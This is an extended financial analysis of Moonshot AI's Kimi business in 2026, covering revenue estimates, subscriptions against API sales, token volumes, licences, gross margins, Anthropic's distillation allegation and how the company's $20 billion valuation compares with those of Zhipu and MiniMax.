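MiniMax is a rough comparison because it also sold a cheap Chinese model, and OpenClaw added an easy way to connect to it in the same update as K2.5. By outside estimates and its own statements, MiniMax's annualized revenue rose from about $100 million at the start of the year to $150 million in February, while Moonshot's roughly quadrupled from a much lower base. This difference suggests that K2.5 itself contributed to Moonshot's growth in the first weeks.

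From March, Moonshot and MiniMax grew at similar rates, each at least doubling its annualized revenue in about two months. This suggests a common cause, most likely the spread of agents that use many tokens and the search for cheaper models to run them. But MiniMax had its own new model in February, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of K2.5.

The April figure is even harder to interpret because Moonshot released K2.6 on April 20, with 11 days of the month left. The company promised more reliable coding over long sessions and better correction of the model's own mistakes. It also raised the limit on sub-agents from 100 to 300, though the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) notes that the 300 figure comes from product material, while a technical report documents K2.5's training. Moonshot also raised prices by 58% for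 new input and 33% for output.

Suppose that K2.6 raised Moonshot's daily sales by half when it came out on April 20, and that sales were otherwise level all month. To reach $16.7 million for April, the company would have had to sell about $470,000 a day before the release, or $172 million annualized. K2.6 would account for only about 16% of the month's revenue. If it doubled daily sales, its share would be about 27%, and annualized sales before the release would have been about $149 million.

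So at least about three-quarters of April's revenue would have come in without K2.6 if the $200 million figure is based on the whole month. K2.6 could account for a much larger share if Moonshot annualized only the last week of April, when the model was already on sale.

### Subscriptions or API?

Accounts from the spring attribute growth to both subscriptions and the API. Jiemian's *Moonshot AI; $2 billion; valuation above $20 billion* relays HF Capital's statement that revenue from both accelerated in April. None of these accounts gives the split between the two.

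The first revenue breakdown came at the end of June, when institutional sources close to Kimi told STAR Market Daily that the API brought in more than 70% of revenue and that its share was still rising, according to TMTPost. They credited the latest growth mainly to developers using newer models. Annualized revenue had passed $300 million by mid-June, so subscriptions brought in less than about $90 million of that.

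If subscription revenue did not shrink between April and June, it was also below about $90 million in April, or 45% of the $200 million. The API would then have already been the larger product, with at least 55% of revenue.

### An estimate of subscribers and tokens

April's annualized revenue of $200 million works out to about $16.7 million a month. At June's split, about $5.0 million of that would have come from subscriptions (30%) and $11.7 million from the API (70%). The real subscription share in April may have been higher, since the API's share was rising.

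If every subscriber paid $19 a month, it would take about 260,000 subscribers to produce $5.0 million in monthly revenue. At an average of $39, it would take about 130,000, and at ¥49 ($7), about 710,000. If subscriptions made up 45% of revenue, the upper limit, there would be about 390,000 subscribers paying $19. Kimi had more than 36 million monthly users in late 2024. Unless most of them had left by April 2026, only a small percentage of users were paying under any of these assumptions.

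For the API, the number of tokens depends heavily on how customers used it. The estimates below apply K2.5's standard prices to $11.7 million of sales:

| Type of use | Cached input | New input | Output | Average price per million tokens | Tokens in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate questions | 0% | 75% | 25% | $1.20 | 10 trillion |
| Shorter agent sessions | 80% | 15% | 5% | $0.32 | 37 trillion |
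| Long agent sessions | 97% | 2% | 1% | $0.14 | 84 trillion |

The shares of each kind of token are assumptions, and the last row has about the same mix as the 50,000-token session described earlier. The middle row comes to about 8.5 trillion tokens a week, three and a half times what MiniMax's M2.5 processed on OpenRouter when it led the ranking. That volume is plausible for a company with large direct customers, because OpenRouter handles only a small share of the world's traffic.

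At K2.6's prices, the $11.7 million in the middle row would pay for only about 25 trillion tokens. Moonshot's API revenue could therefore rise by almost half as customers moved to K2.6 after April 20, even if their usage stayed the same.

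## How much of the money from Kimi does Moonshot keep?

Anyone can download K2.5 and use it commercially without paying Moonshot, and other companies can sell access to it from their own servers. Some of what customers spend on Kimi models therefore goes to those companies and is not part of the $200 million. Moonshot also has to pay for the computing used to produce every answer it sells.

### Why customers pay for a free model

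K2.5 needs expensive machines. Its weights are about 600 gigabytes, and one commenter on Hacker News thought hardware fast enough for agents would cost at least $70,000 to $100,000. On cheaper machines, even a simple request could take minutes.

The same $100,000 would buy about 310 billion tokens through Moonshot's API, or 285 million a day for three years. This assumes a price of $0.32 per million tokens, the average in the earlier estimate for shorter agent sessions. A company that uses fewer tokens than that saves money by paying Moonshot, even before counting electricity and the engineers to look after the machines.

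K3, the much larger model that Moonshot released in July 2026, is even harder to run. Willison notes that its weights take up 1.56 terabytes. Huxiu's *月之暗面，为什么需要一场闪电式IPO？* (2026) puts the minimum for running it at 64 Nvidia H800 chips, which cost more than ¥10 million (about $1.4 million).

Moonshot also gets a head start with each new model. It sold K3 only through its own platform from July 16 until it published the weights 11 days later. Subscribers also get a finished app with Kimi Code and Agent Swarm, while customers who download the weights have to set up similar software themselves.

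But a customer who doesn't want to run servers can also buy from another host. The blog Interconnected points out that some companies will not send confidential data to systems controlled by a Chinese company. Others want to change the model or keep it on their own machines. In July, Moonshot executive Huang Zhenxin said the company does not offer to install Kimi for them (etnet, *【ＡＩ】月之暗面黃震昕否認Kimi K3「蒸餾」，談高定價指SOTA模型應有匹配價格*, 2026). Moonshot's API was also short of capacity in the spring, which gave customers another reason to buy elsewhere.

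### The K2.5 licence and Cursor

Moonshot released K2.5 under a modified version of the MIT licence, a common open-source licence that lets anyone use, change and sell the model for free. Moonshot added one condition, which it had also included in its licence for K2. Any product with more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the model's name. Companies above those thresholds still owe Moonshot no licence fee.

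Cursor, an American company that makes a popular code editor, built a paid product this way. In March 2026 it launched Composer 2, a coding model, without mentioning Kimi. Users soon spotted references to Kimi, and Cursor confirmed that it had built the model on K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that only about a quarter of the computing behind the final model came from the Kimi base, and the rest came from Cursor's own training.

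Moonshot congratulated Cursor in a statement that Willison reproduces, and said that Cursor used K2.5 through Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, as part of an "authorized commercial partnership". The commercial licence also runs through Fireworks, according to The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026). Moonshot may therefore have earned something from Composer 2, but none of the companies has published the terms. The free licence did not require Fireworks to pay for the model, so a paid agreement would probably have covered something extra, such as technical help or permission to leave out the Kimi name.

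Any revenue Moonshot gets from Cursor may not last. Cursor is now training new models from scratch, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, and may soon stop using Kimi's weights.

Fortune reported that Thinking Machines, another American AI company, used K2.5 to generate early training data for its Inkling model. If Thinking Machines ran the downloaded weights itself, it owed Moonshot nothing, no matter how much Kimi contributed to Inkling.

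### A share of other companies' sales

Moonshot changed the terms with K3. Under the new licence, a company that sells access to language models needs a separate agreement with Moonshot if it and its affiliates had more than $20 million in revenue over any 12 months. All revenue counts, not only sales of Kimi, so a host with $25 million in total revenue would need an agreement even if it expected to earn only $10,000 from K3.

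The rule has large exceptions. Companies can use K3 internally for free. A marketplace like OpenRouter, which only passes requests to other companies' servers, needs no agreement, but the large hosts that run the model for it do. The rule also exempts finished products in which the model only powers particular features. A company like Cursor could probably build a coding product on K3 and only have to display the name, if it ran the model itself or used a host with an agreement.

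By August, Moonshot was seeking up to 30% of the largest American hosts' revenue from K3 services, according to Reuters' *Moonshot AI in talks with Microsoft, Amazon, Google over K3 revenue sharing*, which cited three people familiar with the talks. The talks were early, and the companies had not settled how to split the revenue, who could see the data or how Moonshot would check the number of tokens sold. Moonshot had already signed similar deals with some smaller cloud companies. Chinasoft International, a Chinese IT services company, also announced a revenue-sharing agreement in July but did not give the percentage.

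The host pays for the computing, so Moonshot doesn't have to cover that out of its 30% share. The table shows what Moonshot would keep if a customer spent $100 on a Kimi model. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service.

| Who runs the model | Moonshot's revenue | Moonshot's direct costs | Moonshot keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot, at a 20% gross margin | $100 | $80 | $20 |
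| Moonshot, at a 40% gross margin | $100 | $60 | $40 |
| Another host, under the K2.5 licence | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Another host, paying a 30% share | $30 | $0 | $30 |

If Moonshot's gross margin is below 30%, it would keep more from another host's sale than from one of its own. Sales by other hosts would also let Moonshot earn money from customers it doesn't have the servers to supply. Judging by their prices, these hosts had little room to undercut Moonshot. In late July, OpenRouter listed seven providers of K3, and Willison found that most charged the same as Moonshot.

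The new terms carry a political risk. Previously, an American host could download a Kimi model and sell access to it without dealing with Moonshot. Interconnected argues that the US government can more easily prohibit a contract with Moonshot, for example by putting the company on a sanctions list. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that he might add Moonshot to a trade blacklist.

This revenue sharing doesn't explain any of April's $200 million, because K3 came out three months later. In April, Moonshot earned money only from the requests it served itself, apart from any private deals like the one with Fireworks.

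### What it costs to answer a request

K2.5 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion of them for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its parameters are divided into groups and it uses a different selection of groups depending on the token. Each active parameter takes about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, so one token takes about 64 billion operations.

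An H800 chip can do roughly a thousand trillion operations a second. At full speed, it would need about 64 seconds to do the operations for a million tokens. It runs far below full speed when a model is generating a reply, because the chip spends much of its time fetching parameters from memory. A host can fetch them once and use them for many customers' requests at the same time, so a busy service costs much less per token than a quiet one.

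Suppose a chip costs $2 an hour to rent. If it averages 10% of its full speed, a million output tokens take about 640 seconds:

640 ÷ 3,600 × $2 ≈ $0.36

Moonshot charged $3 for those tokens, so it would keep 88% of the price. At 2% of full speed, the cost rises to $1.78 and the margin on output falls to 41%. Both speeds and the rent are assumptions, and the calculation leaves out long requests, idle machines and free users, all of which add to the cost. Even so, Moonshot's margin at the same price could have been high or low, depending on how well it used its chips.

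K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, according to NVIDIA, a little over three times as many as K2.5. The Standard's *Moonshot AI releases full model weights of its Kimi K3* says about 50 billion. Moonshot charges five times as much for K3's output as for K2.5's, so by either count the price rose more than the computing per token. Moonshot's margin on each token probably improved with K3, unless the larger model uses chips less efficiently.

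Chips were scarce in China throughout this period. Demand for AI computing there was 417% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while supply had grown by only 128%, according to Huxiu. US export controls limit access to the best chips, and Chinese alternatives are not yet a full replacement. A shortage makes chips more expensive to rent, but it also keeps Moonshot's servers busy and makes it easier to charge more, as the company did with K2.6. Overall, it could raise or lower Moonshot's margin.

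### Heavy users on fixed prices

On a fixed-price plan, Moonshot bears the cost of heavy use. Agents raise that cost because they can use 100 to 1,000 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, according to udn's *月之暗面Kimi算力 從賣不掉到緊缺只隔了一年*.

Huxiu argued in July that a single day's computing for a heavy user could cost Moonshot more than the ¥59 the user paid for a month. At that rate, the user would cost about ¥1,770 a month, and Moonshot would need the full fees of 29 other subscribers to cover the loss. But Kimi's plans have usage limits, so a user could keep this up all month only if the limits were extremely generous. The claim is better evidence of how costly agents can be than of Moonshot's actual losses.

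Moonshot can also lower usage limits without changing the price. After it released K3.1 Pro in October, subscribers complained that their allowances ran out after a few difficult tasks. One developer sent 49 requests to compare two ¥699 accounts, one on the old plan and one on the new. Measured at API prices, the old plan provided 1.94 times as much usage, which means the new one provided about 48% less for the same money. Huxiu's *KIMI之殇* (2026) cautions that this result may not apply to everyone.

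When K3 overloaded Moonshot's servers in July, the company stopped accepting new subscriptions within 48 hours. Huang said it had given up new revenue to protect the service for existing paying customers. Huxiu instead interpreted the pause as a way to save scarce computing power for business customers, who pay enough to cover the cost of serving them. Both explanations could be true, and both imply that Moonshot did not have enough chips to serve everyone willing to pay.

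### Estimating Moonshot's gross margin

Moonshot has not published a gross margin. The nearest comparisons are with Chinese rivals that have already listed.

MiniMax made a gross profit of $20.1 million on revenue of $79.0 million in 2025, according to CnTechPost's *MiniMax reports 159% revenue surge in 1st post-IPO earnings*. Its gross margin rose to 25.4% from 12.2% in 2024, which the company credited mainly to more efficient models and systems. Revenue grew by about $48.5 million over the year and gross profit by about $16.3 million, so MiniMax kept about 34 cents of each additional dollar, compared with about 25 cents of each dollar overall.

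The two companies sell different mixes of products, though. MiniMax earned $53.1 million from its apps in 2025 and $26.0 million from its API and other business services, according to Zhu's *MiniMax revenue jumps 159% in first results since IPO*. At Moonshot, the API brought in more than 70% of revenue by June 2026. We can therefore infer little about the margin on MiniMax's API from its overall margin. If its apps had only broken even, all of its gross profit would have come from the $26.0 million in business sales, for a 77% margin on those sales.

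Zhipu, the Beijing company behind the GLM models, reportedly had a gross margin of about 41% in 2025 but only 18.9% on its API. Much of its business is installing models on customers' own servers, so the customers provide the computing. Moonshot does not sell that service, so the API figure is the better comparison.

A gross margin of 20% to 40% is a reasonable guess for Moonshot in April. The lower end is close to the margin on Zhipu's API and to MiniMax's average margin, and the upper end allows for busy servers and the higher price of K2.6. A margin of 60% is possible if Moonshot's API was much more efficient than Zhipu's and its subscriptions did not lose money. At a 20% margin, Moonshot would have kept less from each dollar of its own sales than from each dollar of other hosts' sales, if they paid the 30% share it wanted.

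### What is left for research

Gross margin excludes the cost of developing new models, which companies report as research and development. MiniMax spent $253 million on research and development in 2025, including the cloud computing used for training, up from $189 million the year before.

Moonshot's research spending is not public, so the table uses MiniMax's research budget as a comparison for what Moonshot would keep from a full year of sales at April's pace.

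| Gross margin | Gross profit on $200 million | Shortfall against $253 million of research | Revenue needed to cover $253 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $40 million | $213 million | $1,265 million |
| 40% | $80 million | $173 million | $633 million |
| 60% | $120 million | $133 million | $422 million |

Moonshot's $200 million in annualized revenue would not have paid for research on MiniMax's scale, even if computing had cost nothing. Moonshot was still unprofitable in July, according to Huxiu's *K3涨价5倍、估值半年翻7倍* (2026).

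Moonshot saved more than ¥700 million (about $100 million) a year by cutting advertising, according to Huxiu. That is about as much as it would keep from $200 million in sales at a 50% margin. The Kimi app's monthly users fell from 21.65 million to 9.03 million, but most people used Kimi for free, so Moonshot also had to provide less free computing.

Losses of this size did not threaten Moonshot in the short term. Yang wrote in his late-2025 letter that Moonshot held more than ¥10 billion (about $1.4 billion) in cash. Together with the $2 billion from the May round, that would cover the largest shortfall in the table for about 16 years. Yet by June Moonshot was already looking for more money, so it probably expected to spend far more on research and computing than MiniMax had.

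### Anthropic's allegation

In September 2026, Anthropic accused Moonshot of sending some customers' requests to Claude and presenting the answers as Kimi's. Moonshot relayed almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period, most of them to Anthropic's Opus models, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). Anthropic also said that Moonshot saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to train its own models, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic attributed more than 23 million exchanges between May and July to Moonshot's distillation but did not say how many came from Kimi customers.

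Moonshot declined to comment, according to NDTV Profit's *Moonshot Secretly Routed User Requests Through Claude, Anthropic Says*. Another NDTV Profit article reported that the company had still not publicly answered the accusation later that week. In July, before Anthropic's report, Huang had denied that K3 was distilled from Claude and credited Moonshot's own changes to the model's design. His denial does not cover the claim about customers' requests. The Chinese Commerce Ministry has said that accusations of large-scale distillation by Chinese companies have "no factual or legal basis".

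Anthropic can see the requests that reach its servers, so it was in a good position to detect them. But it competes with Moonshot, and outsiders cannot check how it linked the traffic to the company.

The 23 million exchanges date from after April, so the allegation does not directly affect the $200 million figure. At list prices, output from Claude Opus 4.5 cost more than six times as much as output from K2.6. If the allegation is true and Moonshot paid those prices, it would have lost money on every relayed request, but what it actually paid is unknown.

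The relayed requests probably cost Moonshot little in total. At April's pace, Moonshot's revenue in ten days was about $5.5 million. If each of the 300,000 requests cost it 10 cents, the total would have been $30,000, or about 0.5% of that revenue. At a dollar each, it would have been about 5%. The requests would have changed Moonshot's gross margin noticeably only if they were much more common than in the period Anthropic described.

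The larger risk is to future sales. Some customers may have stayed with Kimi because of answers that Claude wrote, and they could be disappointed once Moonshot lost access to Claude. If Moonshot's models learned much from Claude's output, Moonshot may have to spend more on research to keep improving them.

Anthropic said the relayed requests included internal code and working login details from several large Chinese companies. By October, Chinese regulators had opened a data-security investigation into Moonshot and DeepSeek, according to Bloomberg's *Moonshot said to eye Hong Kong IPO in early 2027*. The article did not say whether Anthropic's claims had prompted the investigation. Business customers that no longer trust Moonshot with their data could easily switch to another model, or keep using Kimi through a different host.

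## How far does the revenue explain the $20 billion price?

Moonshot's valuation rose more than fourfold in about half a year, from $4.3 billion in late 2025 to about $20 billion in May 2026. Its sales rose even faster, which seems to explain the increase, though the timing fits less well: Moonshot was already seeking a valuation of about $18 billion in mid-March, when its annualized revenue was half of what it reached in April.

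### From $4.3 billion to $20 billion

The price had climbed slowly before then. Alibaba led a round in February 2024 that valued Moonshot at $2.5 billion, and another round that December valued it at $3 billion, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot AI’s $20bn valuation seals one of China’s fastest AI funding trajectories* (2026). Alibaba, Tencent and IDG Capital were among the investors in a late 2025 round at $4.3 billion, according to KrASIA's *Moonshot AI lines up new funding at USD 4.8 billion valuation*. The table compares the prices since then with Moonshot's sales.

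| Date | Valuation | Annualized revenue | Revenue multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $4.3 billion | about $9 million (estimate) | about 480 |
| January 19, 2026 | $4.8 billion | up to $25 million (estimate) | at least 190 |
| February 17 | $10 billion | about $60 million (estimate) | about 170 |
| March 14 | $18 billion (sought) | just over $100 million | about 180 |
| May 7 | $20 billion | just over $200 million | about 100 |

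The first three revenue figures are rough. January's is the upper limit calculated earlier from the jump in paying users after K2.5's release. December's is calculated backward from January's using the growth rate in Yang's letter, and February's is calculated by assuming steady percentage growth from late January to early March.

Between January and mid-March, price and revenue both grew about fourfold, so the ratio of price to revenue stayed near 180. After that, revenue doubled while the price barely changed.

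Investors were also paying high prices before they had seen much revenue. Moonshot began the talks that led to the $10 billion price in late January, to satisfy demand from investors, according to Bloomberg Law's *China AI Startup Moonshot Targets $10 Billion Valuation* (2026). K2.5 had been on sale for a few days at most. By February 17, when the price became public, existing backers had committed more than $700 million and could have seen about three weeks of strong sales.

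### How a round sets a price

A round's valuation applies the new investors' share price to every share in the company. Suppose Moonshot had 900 million shares before the May round (an invented number) and the new investors bought another 100 million at $20 each. The company would be worth $20 billion on paper, even though nobody paid $20 for the other 900 million shares.

The price therefore depends on the investors who are most willing to pay. Someone who thought Moonshot was worth $8 billion could only stay out of the round. If Moonshot were listed, that person could also sell its shares short, borrowing shares and selling them in the hope of buying them back for less.

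Long-Z, which led the round, already owned part of Moonshot. The Chinese financial news service 智通財經 (2025) reported that it had invested in 2023. A higher price made Long-Z's new shares more expensive but raised the paper value of its old ones, so it had less reason to bargain than a new investor would.

Investors in private companies also usually get preferred shares, which let them take their money back before ordinary shareholders are paid if the company is sold cheaply. Suppose an investor paid $2 billion for a 10% stake and the company later sold for $5 billion. Ordinary shares would return $500 million, while preferred shares could return up to the full $2 billion, depending on what earlier investors are owed. If the May investors got this protection, they paid partly for it, and the $20 billion valuation overstates what the ordinary shares were worth. Meituan has not disclosed the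 terms of its investment.

### Did April's sales set the price?

The Next Web repeated a claim that the doubling of revenue from March to April explained the round's pricing, but did not identify who made the claim. HF Capital's statement, as Bloomberg relayed it, includes the valuation and the revenue but does not attribute the valuation to the revenue. Jiang reports in *Moonshot AI eyes US$30 billion valuation as China’s AI race intensifies* that HF Capital has since deleted its WeChat post about the round.

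The March price is strong evidence against the claim that revenue explains the $20 billion price. On March 14, Bloomberg's *Chinese AI start-up Moonshot seeking funds at US$18 bil valuation* reported that Moonshot wanted to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion. The pre-money valuation in the May round was also about $18 billion. If the March figure was pre-money too, Moonshot's price before new investment stayed about the same while its sales doubled.

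The March and May talks were probably about the same round. On June 8, Bloomberg Law described Moonshot's next round as its third financing in six months, as did *Moonshot AI seeks $30bn valuation, 7x jump in six months* (Dina, 2026). The first two were the money raised around the turn of the year and the Meituan-led round, so a separate March round would make the next one the fourth. Moonshot was also still seeking the $1 billion on March 26, and no report says it closed a round at $18 billion.

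The main evidence for two rounds is LatePost's count, relayed by CnTechPost, that Moonshot closed three rounds totaling $1.9 billion in January and February. The two known amounts, $500 million and $700 million, add up to $1.2 billion. The other $700 million could have been raised at the $18 billion valuation, although LatePost's dates would put it before the March talks became public.

If the March and May reports describe one round, Moonshot had named its price by mid-March, so April's sales cannot have determined it. If they describe two rounds, the price still rose much less than revenue. If Moonshot closed a round in March at a post-money valuation of $18 billion, the price per share did not rise at all, because the May investors started from a pre-money valuation of $18 billion. If the March figure was post-money but that deal never closed, the company's value before new investment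 rose 6%, from $17 billion in March to $18 billion in May. Even if "more than $20 billion" in May meant $22 billion, the rise was at most 18%, while revenue grew by 100%.

April's sales could still have helped Moonshot get its price. The $18 billion was only an asking price in March, and investors might have refused to pay it if revenue had stopped growing at $100 million. Good sales may also be why the round grew from $1 billion to $2 billion.

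The new investors benefited from the delay. If the pre-money price had doubled along with revenue, to $36 billion, their $2 billion would have bought about 5% of Moonshot instead of 10%. By early June the company was seeking a $30 billion valuation, which suggests it also thought the May price was out of date.

### Paying for growth

Investors care about future sales, and Moonshot's revenue was growing so fast that small differences in the forecast greatly change the ratio of price to revenue. If annualized revenue kept doubling every two months after April, it would reach $3.2 billion by the end of December, and the $20 billion valuation would be about six times revenue. If it doubled every six months, it would reach about $500 million by then, and the valuation would be about 40 times revenue.

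Wallstreetcn's *Soaring 5-8 Times Upon Listing* (2026) summarizes an April 22 report on Zhipu and MiniMax in which JPMorgan analysts gave a reason to expect more growth. All the large Chinese model companies said they lacked the computing power to meet demand, so JPMorgan treated their current growth as a minimum. With more chips, they would earn revenue from customers who were still waiting. The bank also found that revenue jumps with each new model instead of rising smoothly. Zhipu had nearly doubled its API prices since the start of the year without losing much demand.

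Moonshot fits this description well. It too was short of capacity, its sales jumped after K2.5, and it raised prices with K2.6.

But a jump after one release does not guarantee another. Keling, a Chinese business that sells video-generating models, had more than $300 million in annualized revenue in January 2026, but its forecast for the whole year was about the same amount because of competition, according to Dolphin Research. JPMorgan said that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent were all pursuing business customers for language models, and that each company would grow more slowly if six to eight companies shared the growth.

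Moonshot's growth is a good reason to pay far more than ten times its revenue, but it does not explain the specific price of $18 billion, since reasonable forecasts could support $5 billion or $50 billion. The share prices of Moonshot's rivals gave investors a more concrete guide.

### The prices of Zhipu and MiniMax

Zhipu and MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in early January, and their shares soared. Moonshot's valuation rose from $4.3 billion to $4.8 billion within a month. Informed sources said investors had quickly reassessed Kimi after seeing how the two stocks performed, according to Wallstreetcn's *Kimi's valuation jumped by $500 million in a month* (2026). The increase came a week before K2.5 was released, so sales of the new model can't explain it.

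By mid-March the stock market valued Moonshot's rivals MiniMax and Zhipu at $30 billion to $40 billion each. That was 200 to 267 times MiniMax's last reported annualized revenue of $150 million. It was 120 to 160 times the annualized revenue from Zhipu's API alone, which reached $250 million that month. The same multiples would value Moonshot, with its $100 million in revenue, at $12 billion to $27 billion. The $18 billion that Moonshot wanted is near the middle of that range.

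The next table uses CnTechPost's market values for May 6, converted at its exchange rate of HK$7.8362 to the dollar. Zhipu was worth HK$414 billion and MiniMax HK$251.7 billion.

| Company | Value | Latest annualized revenue | Multiple | 2025 revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | $20 billion | $200 million (April) | 100 | $6 million to $26 million (estimate) | about 770 to 3,300 |
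| MiniMax | $32.1 billion | $150 million (February) | 214 | $79.0 million | 407 |
| Zhipu | $52.8 billion | $250 million (March, API only) | 211 | $104.8 million | 504 |

South China Morning Post's *Zhipu AI revenue jumps 132% in first post-IPO report, missing estimates* (2026) reports Zhipu's 2025 revenue. Dolphin Research's *Zhipu (Trans)* (2026) summarizes the earnings call that is the source for Zhipu's annualized figure.

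Moonshot was the cheapest of the three relative to annualized revenue, but by far the most expensive relative to 2025 revenue. Investors who believed the spring's sales would last could call it a bargain, although 2025 revenue alone gave almost no support for the price.

The annualized comparison also makes Moonshot look cheaper next to MiniMax than it was, because MiniMax's figure was more than two months old by May 6. The company's later statements suggest annualized revenue of about $230 million to $310 million on that date, for a multiple of roughly 105 to 140. Sacra's estimate of $400 million would lower the multiple to 80, but that estimate is hard to reconcile with MiniMax's half-year results.

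Zhipu's figure leaves out its other business, which brought in $77 million in 2025, about 74% of its revenue. If that business had stayed the same size, Zhipu's total would have been about $327 million and its multiple about 160. Moonshot was therefore somewhat cheaper than its rivals relative to revenue, but still more than half their price.

Some discount makes sense because shares in a private company are hard to sell. In March, Bloomberg judged that Moonshot also trailed both rivals in building a business.

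If valued like its rivals, Moonshot also needed less year-end revenue than they did to justify its price. JPMorgan calculated that investors were betting on Zhipu reaching about $1 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026 and MiniMax about $700 million. Their May 6 valuations were 53 and 46 times those figures, respectively. At those multiples, Moonshot's $20 billion valuation required annualized revenue of only about $380 million to $435 million by December, which meant roughly doubling it again in eight months.

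### How reliable were the rivals' prices?

Only 3.9% of Zhipu's shares and 5.4% of MiniMax's were free to trade after their listings, so a small number of buyers could push up either company's valuation. If the two were overpriced, so was any company that investors valued by comparison with them.

In *From scarcity to execution*, Lee argues that Zhipu's and MiniMax's results never fully supported their valuations. Zhipu's valuation peaked on May 29 at more than 1,000 times its 2025 revenue. By June 12 its shares had fallen by 45%, and MiniMax's by 53%. Restrictions on selling many of the existing shares were due to end in July, but Lee thinks this only partly explains the fall. Investors were also starting to ask how long the companies would need to make money.

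After this drop, MiniMax was worth about $16 billion, or roughly 50 times the annualized revenue it had reported in late May. At that multiple, Moonshot's $200 million would have supported a price of about $10 billion. Zhipu, however, was still worth more in mid-June than on May 6 because its shares had risen sharply during May. An investor valuing Moonshot against its rivals could therefore reach very different prices depending on which rival and which week they used.

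*Is Zhipu's Soaring Stock Price a Sign of a Bubble?* (Miller, 2026) reports that in June, Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye recommended selling Zhipu's shares short. Wang estimated their fair value at HK$407, while they were trading at HK$1,400 to HK$1,500. Even at HK$407 a share, Zhipu would be worth about $23 billion, or around 90 times its annualized API revenue in March. So an investor could agree with Wang that Zhipu was trading at more than three times its fair value and still think that 100 times revenue was a normal price for a Chinese AI lab.

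JPMorgan disagreed and recommended both stocks in April, with target prices of HK$950 for Zhipu and HK$1,100 for MiniMax. Seven weeks later, Zhipu was above its target and MiniMax was at HK$396.

### Few labs to buy, and a listing ahead

Analysts on both sides attributed the rivals' high multiples to scarcity. Xiong Wei, who covers Chinese internet companies at UBS, said investors have very few listed language-model companies to choose from worldwide. Lee cites this as a more important reason for the high prices than the companies' results. JPMorgan also saw a scarcity premium and expected it to last another 6 to 12 months.

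Private investors also had few choices. DeepSeek was raising outside money for the first time, at a valuation of up to $50 billion. More investors also wanted a stake in a Chinese lab. Long-Z partner Wang Xinyu said in December 2025 that when the fund first backed Kimi, people had many questions about how far China was behind the US in AI. Two years later, Wang said, those questions had become rare. At the same conference, Yin Le of Zhenge Fund put the gap at half a year.

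TechNode reported that the February round raised more than its target, which fits this account. But the shortage of labs had existed for months before Moonshot's price rose sharply. The shortage explains why investors would pay a great deal for any strong Chinese lab, and K2.5 and its sales helped make Moonshot one.

A stock market listing would let the new investors sell their shares to the same eager public. By March 26, Moonshot had approached the banks CICC and Goldman Sachs about a listing, according to Wallstreetcn's *Moonshot AI Reportedly Considering Hong Kong Listing with Valuation at $18 Billion* (2026). If Moonshot had listed at MiniMax's May 6 value of $32 billion, an investor who bought in at the $20 billion valuation would have gained about 60% before dilution, even with no growth in sales.

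They could not count on that gain. The talks were at an early stage, and a Hong Kong listing also needs approval from China's securities regulator, which may hesitate over companies in strategic technologies (Gordon, 2026, *Moonshot, DeepSeek, and the Great Chinese AI IPO Rush*). Existing shareholders also usually have to wait after a listing before they can sell, from about six months to a year at Zhipu and MiniMax. Shares of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, fell from HK$250 to HK$120 in the six months when such restrictions were ending.

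Moonshot's own listing would also make publicly traded Chinese labs less scarce. JPMorgan pointed to Cambricon, once the only pure AI chipmaker listed in mainland China. Three others listed in December 2025 and January 2026. Analysts then raised their revenue forecasts for Cambricon by 17%, but its share price slipped and its valuation multiple shrank by 25% to 30%. A cut of that size would lower Moonshot's valuation from $20 billion to about $14–15 billion.

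The comparison with Zhipu and MiniMax is the best supported of these explanations. It accounts for the rise in January, before K2.5, and for a price near $18 billion in March. Investors needed revenue to multiply, but they took the size of the multiple from the stock market. The link to share prices was loose, though. In early June, Moonshot was asking for a higher price while MiniMax's shares were collapsing.

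### Working back from $20 billion

Another way to judge the price is to ask how large Moonshot would have to become for its investors to do well. Suppose they want to triple their money in five years, a return of about 25% a year. Moonshot will issue more shares in later rounds and to its staff, which reduces each investor's percentage. LatePost reported that the company planned to increase employee stock options significantly in 2026 because competitors were trying to hire its researchers. If this dilution comes to 20%, the investors' 10% stake shrinks to 8%. For that 8% to be worth $6 billion, the company must be worth:

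$6 billion ÷ 0.08 = $75 billion

The revenue this requires depends on the exit multiple, which is the multiple of revenue that buyers will pay in 2031. At ten times revenue, Moonshot would need $7.5 billion a year, or 37.5 times April's annualized $200 million. Its revenue would have to roughly double every year for five years.

| Exit multiple | Revenue needed in 2031 | Growth from $200 million | Average growth per year |
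|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $15 billion | 75-fold | 137% |
| 10 | $7.5 billion | 37.5-fold | 106% |
| 20 | $3.75 billion | about 19-fold | 80% |
| 50 | $1.5 billion | 7.5-fold | 50% |
| 100 | $750 million | 3.75-fold | 30% |

The assumptions in the last row conflict, since few buyers would pay 100 times revenue for a company growing at only 30% a year. High multiples go with fast growth, and growth usually slows as a company gets larger, so an exit multiple of 10 or 20 is a safer assumption than 50.

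How far revenue explains the price also depends on Moonshot's gross margin. A company valued at ten times revenue is valued at 50 times gross profit if its gross margin is 20%, but only about 17 times if its margin is 60%. JPMorgan expected investors to focus more on margins and cash once Anthropic or OpenAI went public, which would hurt companies with fast sales growth and thin profits.

Tripling is also a modest goal if the investment could fail completely. With an even chance of losing everything, investors would need to get back six times their money if the investment succeeded to triple it on average. Moonshot would then have to be worth $150 billion, which would take $15 billion in revenue at a valuation of ten times revenue. For investors just to get their money back at that multiple, Moonshot would have to be worth $25 billion and have $2.5 billion in revenue, which takes average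 growth of 66% a year.

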